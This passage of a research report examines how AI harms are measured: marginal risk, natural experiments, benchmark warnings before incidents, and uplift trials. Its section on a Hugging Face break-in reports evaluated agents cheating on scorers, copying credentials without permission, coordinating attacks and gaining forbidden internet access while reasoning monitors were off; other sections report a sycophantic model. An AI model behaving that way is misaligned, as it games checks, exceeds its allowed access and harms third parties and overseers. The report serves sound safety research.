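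Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found six incomplete. None of the six could establish on its own that open models had increased the risk to society, though this didn't make the studies wrong. In two analyses of their own, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws. They judged it considerable for fake intimate images, because open models let people with no expertise make images of a particular person. They made the judgment about software flaws in February 2024, partly because there were no known cases, and expected such judgments to change as models improved.

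Proposals for deciding whether to release a model have since adopted the comparison. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reserves its most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones. It acknowledges that most evaluations still lack systematic baselines, and that a comparison on release day can't determine what harm a model will later cause, because users can retrain it once they have downloaded it.

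*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) translates the thresholds in companies' own safety policies into expected harm, separating baseline harm from what AI adds. In its cybersecurity example, public access to the most advanced models exceeded the proposed limit as of June 2026, even with strong safeguards. Only internal company use was clearly below it. But the inputs are assumed scenarios, and the paper recommends replacing them with estimates calibrated on past harm and audited data on safeguards. Measuring marginal risk was supposed to make the missing counts less important, but the calculation still depends on them.

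David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, objects to treating marginal risk as an official standard. A laboratory with a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic isn't excused by a second laboratory that is just as careless. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1 percent in a month, the total rises by about 10 percent, though each can call its own contribution small. The baseline also rises with each release, so ten successive releases that each add 5 percent to the risk from the tools already available leave the risk 63 percent higher than at the start.

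One reply is that developers don't justify their work this way; they believe that taking part improves the odds of a good outcome. Krueger answers that the criticism is of the standard, not of anyone's private reasons. Another reply corrects Krueger's suggestion that, with three to ten leading developers, each adds roughly a third to a tenth of the total risk. If three developers each have an 80 percent chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and the first such AI has a 90 percent chance of being unsafe, the total risk is 89.3 percent. Without the third developer it would be 86.4 percent, so the third adds only 2.9 percentage points.

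Krueger accepted the correction, but it arguably strengthens the objection. Each of the three developers can truthfully report a marginal risk of 2.9 points. Together these come to 8.6 points, while the total risk is 89.3. As with the six chatbots and the fraud script, most of the harm is attributed to no one when each developer takes the others as given.

Marginal risk can be defended more modestly, as only an estimate of what withholding a model would prevent, given everything else already available. Kapoor and colleagues never offered it as a complete basis for release decisions. Measuring how much risk AI has added altogether requires a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2022. A developer that reported both figures would meet much of Krueger's objection, though not the moral part.

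### Experiments that nobody planned

A company could get a good estimate of prevented harm by introducing a safeguard in stages. Suppose it switches on a new filter in ten randomly chosen countries in March and in ten others in June. The harm in the second group from March to June indicates how much the first group would have had without the filter. Attackers who disguise their location would make the comparison less accurate, and researchers would also need to measure harm that moves to other companies' models.

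Something similar, but unplanned and much messier, happened with Grok's image editing. The New York Times (2026) reported that after Elon Musk posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini, Grok generated more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. On 9 January, Grok's developer, xAI, limited image generation on X to paying users but left the separate app open (Bloomberg, *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content*, 2026). On 14 January, X announced wider restrictions on undressing real people (Mahima Kapoor, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, 2026).

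AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) compared samples of images from before and after the first change. The share showing people in minimal clothing fell from around half in late December to below 10 percent by 13 and 14 January. Most of the fall seems to have come before X announced the wider restrictions, and the paywall, unannounced filters and public outrage could all have contributed. Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit images than X, including full nudity, so some of the abuse may have moved there, where it was less visible.

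The restrictions didn't end the sexualised images on X either. Fontana and colleagues found that, from 19 February to 27 March, about 3 percent of the public conversations in which Grok generated an image contained sexualised images of real people, probably without their consent. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier 10 percent, which included any scanty clothing.

Harm from Grok is unusually easy to count because the image is itself the abuse and Grok posted it publicly. Counting outputs therefore comes close to counting harm. Comparing harm across companies is harder. CIR's *Grok'd* observes that image tools with basic filters, such as ChatGPT, have been far less visibly abused, and suggests that the filters work. They may, but ChatGPT delivers its images privately, so abuse there would be less visible with or without filters.

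X also blocked such edits in some countries, including the UK, which could have let researchers compare countries. But TechSpot cites tests by The Verge in which UK users could still use free accounts to undress real women in images. No published study appears to have used the staggered restrictions to estimate harm to victims.

The closest thing to a natural experiment on harm involves a law and a website rather than a model's safeguards. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images, real or fake, without consent. A week later MrDeepfakes, a leading site for such fakes, shut down. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied what happened on three other sites. For each deepfake section they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of the site's other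 pornography sections that matched its activity before April. They used the mix's later activity to estimate how much deepfake posting there would have been without the two events.

Posting rose above the estimate instead of falling. One site's deepfake section gained 737 posts a week, and a request board on 4chan gained 3,294. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts on that board, 86 percent asked for fake sexual images, mostly of private individuals such as classmates and colleagues. Two related sections on the third site didn't change significantly.

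Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro attribute the rise mainly to activity moving between sites. Migration from MrDeepfakes probably can't explain all of it, because that site averaged roughly 130 posts a week (48,734 over about seven years). Image generators were also improving throughout 2025, which would increase deepfake posting but not other pornography, so a control built from other pornography can't remove that effect. On the first site, the increase began in March, before the vote. The 4chan result has a p-value of 0.10, the lowest possible with so few comparison boards, and the forum had been offline for 11 days just before the vote. The study is good evidence that the law and the shutdown didn't suppress deepfakes on these sites, but much weaker evidence that they caused the increase.

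Bans and outages offer another opportunity to measure harm, because they remove a model from many people at once. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, and economists used the ban to study programmers' output. Washington University in St. Louis (2023) describes a study of the ban's effect on Italian companies' share prices. No study seems to have examined whether fraud, self-harm or other harms fell during the ban. A month may be too short to show a change in rare events, and many Italians got around the block within days.

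### Linking use to outcomes

Medical records are the most promising source of evidence on harms that people suffer through their own use of a chatbot. If users consented, researchers could link their chatbot activity to later hospital admissions and compare people who received a new safeguard early with people who received it late. Lai and colleagues note that this would need cooperation between AI companies and health services and would raise serious privacy problems.

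Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, reports on a study at one large medical centre, where 61 percent of the cases that clinicians connected with chatbots were first episodes of psychosis. That proportion may help doctors decide whom to ask about chatbot use, but estimating how often chatbots bring on psychosis would require knowing how many similar people used them and stayed well. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that the published cases cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, calls for studies that follow whole populations over time. No such study of a chatbot safeguard appears to exist for psychosis or suicide.

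Fraud has better outcome records, because victims, banks and police were recording losses long before generative AI. Lai and colleagues suggest starting with scams that imitate the voice or face of someone the victim knows, since the victim can often confirm afterwards that the recording was fake. Researchers could then count AI-assisted frauds and the money lost to them. But the criminal uses the model, not the victim, so banks rarely record which model was used, let alone whether another model had refused first. To connect a fall in losses to one company's safeguard, investigators would have to trace a sample of frauds to the tools used. No published study appears to have done this.

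## Where people were harmed, had the benchmarks given warning?

Published benchmarks gave no clear warning in any of four prominent cases of harm from 2025 and 2026, although in two of them a poor score on a loosely related test came first. A benchmark counts here as giving warning if a bad score appeared before the harm, on a test of the behaviour that caused it. These harms and the earlier scores are well documented, but nobody can list the harms that safeguards prevented.

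### The sycophantic version of GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began sending ChatGPT users an updated version of its GPT-4o model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

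The company's safety tests that could block the update's release mostly checked whether a malicious user could get harmful help, and some covered questions about suicide and health. The updated model mostly did well on tests of its general behaviour. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although such tests existed, including one in Ren and colleagues' 2024 study of chat models.

OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Their approval was a poor check because people often like being agreed with and may rate a sycophantic model more highly. OpenAI suspects that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to the training signals helped cause the problem. The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

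By August OpenAI had a sycophancy test. *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052, a fall of 64 percent (lower is better). In early measurements of live traffic, sycophantic responses fell by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying users. These similar falls suggest that a benchmark can predict a behaviour in real use if it tests for that behaviour. But this is only one pair of models, and OpenAI had used a similar sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. The figures also don't measure how many people acted on bad advice.

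### Self-harm in long conversations

All of GPT-4o's responses were acceptable on OpenAI's standard self-harm test, but it did much worse on Production Benchmarks, a newer set of tests with longer conversations that resemble real use. On the newer set, 84.9 percent of its responses were acceptable when users expressed an intention to harm themselves, and 73.5 percent when they asked for instructions. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the results for both tests.

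These results appeared in August 2025, more than a year after GPT-4o's release and about four months after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had used ChatGPT, died by suicide. His family sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint contrasts the 100 percent and 73.5 percent scores, according to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's ChatGPT-assisted death*. It also alleges that OpenAI moved up GPT-4o's release to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible", the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. A separate complaint from June 2026, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), alleges that the company compressed months of safety testing into a week.

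OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In its court filing, described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. It also said Raine had told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts years before he started using it.

The gap between the two scores is mainly evidence that the perfect score carried little information. OpenAI describes the standard test as saturated and no longer useful for tracking progress. The gap doesn't isolate the effect of longer conversations. OpenAI built the newer set around cases that its models handled badly, so some of the drop would have occurred at any length. The company's system cards also generally take comparison scores from the latest version of each older model, which may not be the version Raine used.

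In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged a problem with long conversations and described work to keep its safeguards reliable in them. It also said its filters had missed some content, usually because they underestimated how severe it was. The Raine family's complaint alleges an extreme example in which OpenAI's moderation tool put the self-harm risk of the last photograph Raine uploaded at 0 percent, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen’s Suicide*.

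OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.15 percent of weekly users show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. For every million users, that is about 1,500, 700 and 1,500 people a week, with some overlap.

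When OpenAI launched the August 2025 version of its default model, it had no standard release tests for mental health or emotional reliance. It later built these tests and ran them on that version. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports scores of 0.273 for mental health and 0.507 for emotional reliance, the two lowest of the model's 13 scores. They are low partly because OpenAI built these tests, too, around conversations that existing models handled badly.

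An updated model in October did much better, and OpenAI also estimated how far undesired responses had fallen in live use.

| Subject | Test failures, August model | Test failures, October model | Fall in test failures | Estimated fall in live use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 3% | 94% | 80% |

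The tests correctly predicted the direction of each change but overestimated two of the improvements. The live figure for self-harm also reflects other safeguards that OpenAI introduced alongside the model. Clinicians who rated responses for the company agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so whether a response counts as undesired is partly a matter of opinion. OpenAI doesn't report whether fewer users came to harm.

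### Sexualised images from Grok

In hindsight, Grok-4's HarmBench score looks like a warning. It was less than half that of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it was available in November 2025, weeks before the surge of sexualised images on X.

Grok-4's weak HarmBench result was at best a vague warning. HELM Safety's version of HarmBench consists of written requests to a language model, while the harm came from a tool that edits photographs. Grok-4 also did well on the suite's four other datasets, and weak HarmBench results were common among open models, most of which never became known for anything like the Grok episode. The harm depended heavily on how the product worked. Users could ask Grok in a public thread for an altered picture of a real person, and Grok would post the result there.

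Kapoor and colleagues had given a more specific warning in a 2024 risk analysis, where they judged that open image models added considerably to the risk of fake intimate images. Grok made such images even easier to produce because users didn't have to install anything.

xAI doesn't appear to have published any test of how Grok edited photographs of real people before the episode. Outside researchers later measured the problem by sampling images that Grok had posted on X. This shows what users obtained, but it isn't a test that xAI could run on its next model before release. Such a test would be easy to build: consenting adults could supply ordinary photographs, and testers could count how often the tool agreed to undress them. They would have to run it separately on X, the website and the app, because the restrictions differed.

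### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the evaluation, ExploitGym, each agent's task is to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access.

About two weeks earlier, the independent evaluator METR (2026) had reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The cheating made Sol's ability hard to measure. METR estimated that Sol had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, or more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

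METR found the result partly reassuring. The misbehaviour was fairly open, and OpenAI had detected and reported incidents of its own, so METR thought the company would probably notice worse tendencies such as systematic power-seeking. It also credited OpenAI with extensive monitoring of internal use. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) later disclosed that the monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on the evaluations that led to the break-in, so METR's inference depended on monitoring that covered only some of the company's work.

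OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) came out on 9 July, the day after agents set up the message board they used to coordinate the attack. It reports that in testing, GPT-5.6 Sol could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself, and that Sol went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5 had. In one case inside OpenAI, Sol searched hidden stores of login credentials and copied some to another machine without permission. By 11 July, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

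The earlier results pointed to the kind of behaviour seen in the attack, but they came from a different model than the one that carried out most of it. That model was an unreleased research model, and no public score for it appears to have existed. Sol agents played a smaller part, reproducing one exploit and copying some private evaluation data into a public dataset.

Afterwards, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Together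 they reached milestones no agent could have reached alone, so testing agents one at a time would have underestimated what they could do together.

METR's figures are approximate. The team spent six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. Its review did not cover the earlier incidents during training or the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

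OpenAI has since built an evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. A good score for the public product could therefore badly understate how often the same model would compromise infrastructure in an internal experiment.

The clearest early warning came from an observation rather than a benchmark. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not grasp the significance. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The published results give some reason to think cheating and overstepping were foreseeable, but they didn't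 predict an attack on another company.

### Comparing benchmarks with incident records

A systematic comparison would count the categories in an incident database that safety benchmarks test, then check whether the tests resemble the incidents. No published study appears to have done both.

The second step matters because category names can make coverage look better than it is. OpenAI's standard test covered self-harm, and HELM Safety covers sexual content and harassment. Judging by names alone, we would count both the self-harm cases and the Grok images as covered. But OpenAI's test could no longer distinguish between models, and HELM Safety contained no photographs.

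A more useful comparison would also record whether an incident involved text or images, one message or a long conversation, and a chatbot or a group of agents. It would also record whether the user wanted the harmful result, since a refusal test can't detect a model that harms people by agreeing with them. Because incident databases over-represent newsworthy events, the comparison could show which tests are missing but not how much each gap matters.

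### Why four failures can't settle the question

These cases were selected because something went wrong, so they show what benchmarks missed but not how often a good score was followed by no harm. Suppose 10 of 100 model releases led to documented harm, and a benchmark had flagged 4 of those 10 beforehand. Its value as a predictor depends on how many of the other 90 it also flagged.

| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
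|---|---|---|
| Releases flagged | 5 | 30 |
| Flagged releases that led to harm | 4 (80%) | 4 (13%) |
| Releases not flagged | 95 | 70 |
| Unflagged releases that led to harm | 6 (6%) | 6 (9%) |

Benchmarks A and B each flagged four of the 10 harmful releases and missed the other six. A flag from A is a strong sign of trouble and a flag from B is a weak one, but studying only the harmful releases would not reveal this difference.

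Hindsight adds another bias. Every major model has dozens of scores, so after an incident it is easy to find a low one that seems relevant, as with Grok-4 and HarmBench. Successful warnings also tend to go unrecorded, because if a developer sees a bad score and fixes the model before release, there is no incident to study.

### Direct checks against later events

Recording forecasts for every release and comparing them with what follows would avoid these problems. The closest published work, OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecasts behaviour rather than harm. It tested how well replaying past conversations with a new model predicts that model's misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, when the rate of a kind of misbehaviour in live use changed by at least half, the forecast had the direction right 92 percent of the time. The method also did better than forecasts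 from deliberately difficult conversations, which resemble the material in OpenAI's usual benchmarks.

OpenAI used the method again in the GPT-5.6 card, forecasting that Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's internal coding work. Monitoring showed an increase of similar size. But OpenAI couldn't fairly check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed its method.

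Ordinary benchmark scores did less well in a small comparison from November 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports early measurements from live traffic for two new models. The table compares these with OpenAI's published benchmark scores for the same models and their predecessors. Higher benchmark scores are better. Self-harm has separate scores for users' intentions and requests for instructions.

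| Subject and model | Benchmark score, old model to new | Live measurement of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health, Instant | 0.944 to 0.883 | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Mental health, Thinking | 0.466 to 0.684 | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Emotional reliance, Instant | 0.986 to 0.945 | Worse, low confidence |
| Emotional reliance, Thinking | 0.812 to 0.785 | Better, high confidence |
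| Self-harm, Instant | 0.893 to 0.909; 0.943 to 0.950 | No change, low confidence |
| Self-harm, Thinking | 0.959 to 0.958; 0.979 to 0.950 | Better, low confidence |

The benchmark and the live measurement moved in the same direction in two of the six rows and in opposite directions in three. The only live result with high statistical confidence contradicts the benchmark. Most of the score changes are small, so chance may explain some of the disagreement. Together with the October results, the table suggests that these benchmarks can detect large improvements but are unreliable for small ones.

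The benchmarks may be at least as good a guide to harm as the live measurements. OpenAI says its benchmarks test near-worst cases, typically very long conversations in which an earlier model has already behaved badly. If most serious harm happens in such conversations, a model could improve on average while becoming more dangerous to the few people at greatest risk.

The benchmarks also change over time. The August 2025 model scored 0.507 on emotional reliance in October's document and 0.688 in November's. A reader comparing the two documents could mistake a change in the test for a change in the model.

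No published study appears to have correlated safety scores with rates of harm across models. Researchers would have to choose a harm traceable to a particular model, record each model's safety scores at release, and find out how many people used it and how many were harmed. They would need about 29 models for an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, and about 85 for a correlation of 0.3. Models from the same company share training methods and filters, so the study would need even more models, or models from more companies.

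Outsiders can't currently do this work alone, because real conversations are private. OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative evidence about how leading models behave is often available only to the companies that built them. But those companies rarely learn what happened to a user after the conversation ended.

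## How does an uplift study measure what a model adds?

An uplift study tests whether people can do more with a model's help. Researchers give the model to some people and an alternative to others, set both groups the same task, and compare the results. Researchers can't learn this from records of conversations, which show only what the model told people.

Organisations use "uplift" in different ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the research organisation RAND applies it to any improvement in human performance, the UK AI Security Institute applies it to harmful tasks, and OpenAI has applied it to differences between versions of a model. In this section, it means how much better a person can perform a task with a model than with a stated alternative. Uplift can be zero or negative.

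### From a threat to an estimate

Researchers first choose a threat and a kind of user, because the same model can help one person a great deal and another not at all. A student might need a chatbot to explain a laboratory method that a virologist uses every week. Researchers can't readily recruit real attackers, so students and professionals usually stand in for them. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies, one of whom warned that finding no uplift on one route to an attack doesn't rule out uplift on the others.

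Researchers then assign participants to the groups at random. This makes the groups alike on average, so the control group's results estimate how the model group would have done without the model. If participants chose their own group, the most enthusiastic might choose the model, and the effect of their enthusiasm would look like uplift.

Researchers also decide whether to test the model with its safeguards on, to measure what the product gives an ordinary user, or off, to measure what someone could do after getting past them. The research organisation Active Site switched off the safety classifiers for its laboratory trial of 153 novices, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. A trial that tested both settings could estimate how much the safeguards reduce uplift.

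Researchers need to fix the outcome and the threshold for concern before the results come in. If a model has no effect and they test 20 independent outcomes at the 5 percent level, they have a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Graders also shouldn't know which participants had the model. Hong and colleagues lowered one success threshold after the laboratory work ended, but before they knew which group each result came from, so they couldn't have chosen the change to favour either group. Participants, unlike graders, always know whether they have a chatbot, and their expectations of it can affect how hard they try.

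The last step is to estimate the uplift, as a difference or a ratio. If 30 of 100 people complete a task with the model and 20 of 100 complete it with internet search, the difference is 10 percentage points and the ratio is 1.5.

- As a difference, the uplift is 30% − 20% = 10 percentage points.
- As a ratio, the uplift is 30% ÷ 20% = 1.5.

The difference in success rates is more useful than their ratio for estimating harm, because multiplying the difference by the number of people who try gives the number of extra successes. A model that raises the success rate from 1 to 3 percent triples it but adds 20 successes per 1,000 people who try, while one that raises it from 30 to 60 percent doubles it and adds 300.

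### Amazon's trial of attack planning

One of the largest uplift studies so far tested a pre-release Amazon model on planning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, report it in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. Earlier studies had differed on who takes part, which threats count and how much improvement matters, so the researchers wanted separate, explicit rules for each.

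For three of the four domains, participants needed at least one college-level course in a relevant subject and couldn't hold a degree in it, though they could be studying for one. The nuclear domain had no minimum and allowed at most two relevant courses. Gupta and colleagues reason that people with no training couldn't act on a model's guidance and that experts wouldn't need it. They add that including experts would inflate the measured effect, but this is less convincing because random assignment would put experts in both groups. Because the trial excluded experts, it also can't show how much a model helps a skilled team.

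More than 7,000 people received invitations, and 527 produced usable work. The organisers gave everyone in a domain the same scenario and budget, and divided them into three groups with similar experience of language models.

| Group | Day 1 (six hours) | Day 2 (four hours) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Plan with a search engine | Revise the plan with the model |
| B | Plan with a search engine | Absent |
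| C | Plan with the model | Absent |

This design separates two kinds of help. The researchers estimated generative uplift, or help creating a plan, by comparing group C's plans with the first-day plans of groups A and B. They estimated revisionist uplift, or help improving an existing plan, by comparing the two versions of group A's plans.

Two technical experts and two specialists in terrorist or criminal operations rated each plan, and another expert joined when ratings differed widely. The 67 experts who took part scored accuracy, completeness and the chance of success without being told whether the plan's author had used the model. Facilitators deleted revealing phrases such as "the LLM told me", although an expert might still have recognised a chatbot's style.

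Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale's range, such as 10 percentage points on a 0-to-100 percent estimate of success. At least one measure had to meet both criteria in both comparisons.

| Domain | Group A | Group B | Group C | Model's instruction rated expert-level | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 45 | 47 | 45 | 69% | No |
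| Biological | 45 | 45 | 49 | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 43 | 42 | 35 | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 45 | 44 | 46 | 26% | No |

(These group sizes add up to 531, four more than the paper's total.)

The chemical and radiological rows show why judging a model's answers is not enough to measure uplift. Experts gave the model's instruction similarly high ratings in both domains, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift over plans made with a search engine.

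The radiological finding is less clear than it appears in the table. The rule requires uplift in both comparisons, but Gupta and colleagues emphasize help in creating plans in their discussion, and in the appendix they describe the result as only "slightly above" the threshold. Amazon then trained the model not to give the kinds of help the trial had identified and updated its content filters. Gupta and colleagues say the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a retest, but they give no figures.

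The comparison for revised plans has a more basic weakness, because Group A had both the model and four more hours on the second day. Any improvement could therefore come from the model, the extra time or both. A fourth group that spent those four hours revising with a search engine would have separated the two effects.

The three negative results don't show that the model gave no help. Gupta and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent significance level by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, each would need a p-value below 0.0025 to count as significant. A study with groups of 45 and 92 people would then have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, compared with 0.5 without the correction. Smaller effects would usually go undetected.

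Nobody carried out the plans, so every estimate of success is an expert's judgement. On average, experts gave the model-assisted radiological plans a 21 percent chance of causing mass casualties, but none of the 42 past radiological plots in the paper's comparison database caused as many as 100 casualties. Either these plans were far better than real ones or the experts overestimated their chances of success. Overestimation would affect all groups, so the differences between groups are more trustworthy than the percentages.

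### Compared with what?

The same model can look dangerous or harmless depending on the control group. Suppose 10 percent of novices succeed with internet search, 25 percent with last year's model, 30 percent with a rival company's current model and 32 percent with a new model. The new model's uplift is 22 percentage points over internet search, 7 over last year's model and 2 over the rival's. Only the comparison with internet search measures how much the new model adds to a world without chatbots. For marginal risk, the relevant comparison is with the rival's model.

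Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) assesses the marginal biological risk of Beam, an open-weight model, using a competitor's model as the control. Ten novices used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. Each had five hours to write a plan for a biological weapon, with no other source of help. Aliases hid the models' names from the participants, and an expert graded the plans against 14 indicators.

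The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, more than 16 times as high. But nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero, and one Kimi user scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi average would fall to about 1.1.

Reflection AI acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant, yet concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't support that conclusion because it had no internet-only group, so it couldn't measure what either model adds to ordinary search. Ten people are also too few to rule out occasional success. If none of ten Beam users gets a high score, the true share who would could still be as high as 26 percent, with 95 percent confidence. A safety study is meant to find results like the Kimi user's score of 56, since one capable attacker may be enough to cause serious harm.

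Participants in an internet-only group may still be exposed to AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such evaluations, warns that search engines now include AI answers and that participants may consult a chatbot after hours. Either would make the measured uplift too small. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the control group's devices and network, but 4 of the group's 76 members still reported using them occasionally.

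### Skill, time and physical work

An uplift study measures the model and its users together. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected a person who had never used generative AI to gain little from it, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. Researchers can train all participants beforehand, as Hong and colleagues did for four hours, or balance experience across the groups. Neither method shows what people will be able to do after using a model for a year, so a result that was accurate at the time of the study can still understate the model's eventual effect.

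Giving participants more time can shrink or increase the measured uplift. It may shrink because people using a search engine have time to find what a chatbot would have told them in minutes, or grow because chatbot users learn to ask better questions. Amazon's participants had six hours to create a plan, while those in the Active Site trial had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions.

Written plans also don't test manual skill. A model can supply a correct protocol that a novice still can't carry out, so a study that grades plans may overstate what people could do in a laboratory. Laboratory trials test manual skill directly, but for safety they use harmless substitutes for the dangerous task. They also usually supply the equipment, in which case their results don't show whether a novice could have obtained it.

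### What ten people can show

Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States ran a small pilot, which Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to complete a common, harmless procedure that takes three days. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. Anyone who failed could try once more.

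| Measure of success | With o1 | Internet only | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 40 points | 3.0 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 20 points | 1.3 |
| Chemical analysis confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 20 points | 1.5 |

The model tripled success by one measure and raised it by a third by another. The second attempt helped the internet group more, which fits the idea that extra time can reduce uplift.

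Even the threefold ratio is weak evidence. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from roughly 16 points worse with the model to 73 points better.

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect that exists. Suppose o1 truly raised first-attempt success from 20 to 60 percent. A trial with five people in each group would find a significant difference only about 14 percent of the time. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, the trial would need between 20 and 30 people in each group.

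The pilot's control group, which used the internet, also had an easier task than a real novice would, because experts helped anyone who was stuck. Most of the group eventually finished. If nearly everyone succeeds without a model, adding one can't improve the result much.

A task can also be too hard. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them, which required about 75 people in each group. The actual rates were 6.6 percent without models and 5.2 percent with them. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

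Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should describe how people use a model rather than test for a significant difference. While they were preparing the pilot, for instance, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Observations like this help explain why a model fails to help and where a safeguard might work. But a company deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how large the uplift could be, which it can't learn from a description of ten people.

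### The case for making uplift a core measure

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that a core measure of AI safety should be uplift, meaning how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm. Benchmarks test a model alone. Human raters judge its answers without trying to use them, and red-teamers usually stop once they obtain harmful content. None of these methods compares what a person can do with and without the model, even though leading companies' safety policies refer to meaningfully or significantly helping attackers.

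Existing studies rarely provide that comparison in a usable form. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations on harmful tasks, of which four don't state a sample size and only one released its data. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with interviewees had a median of 110 participants, ranging from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose testing at least three conditions: people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. The model-alone condition shows whether participants contributed anything or merely passed on the model's answer. The main result would be the ratio of performance with the model to performance without it. If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, and the researchers treat this as a warning of a new capability.

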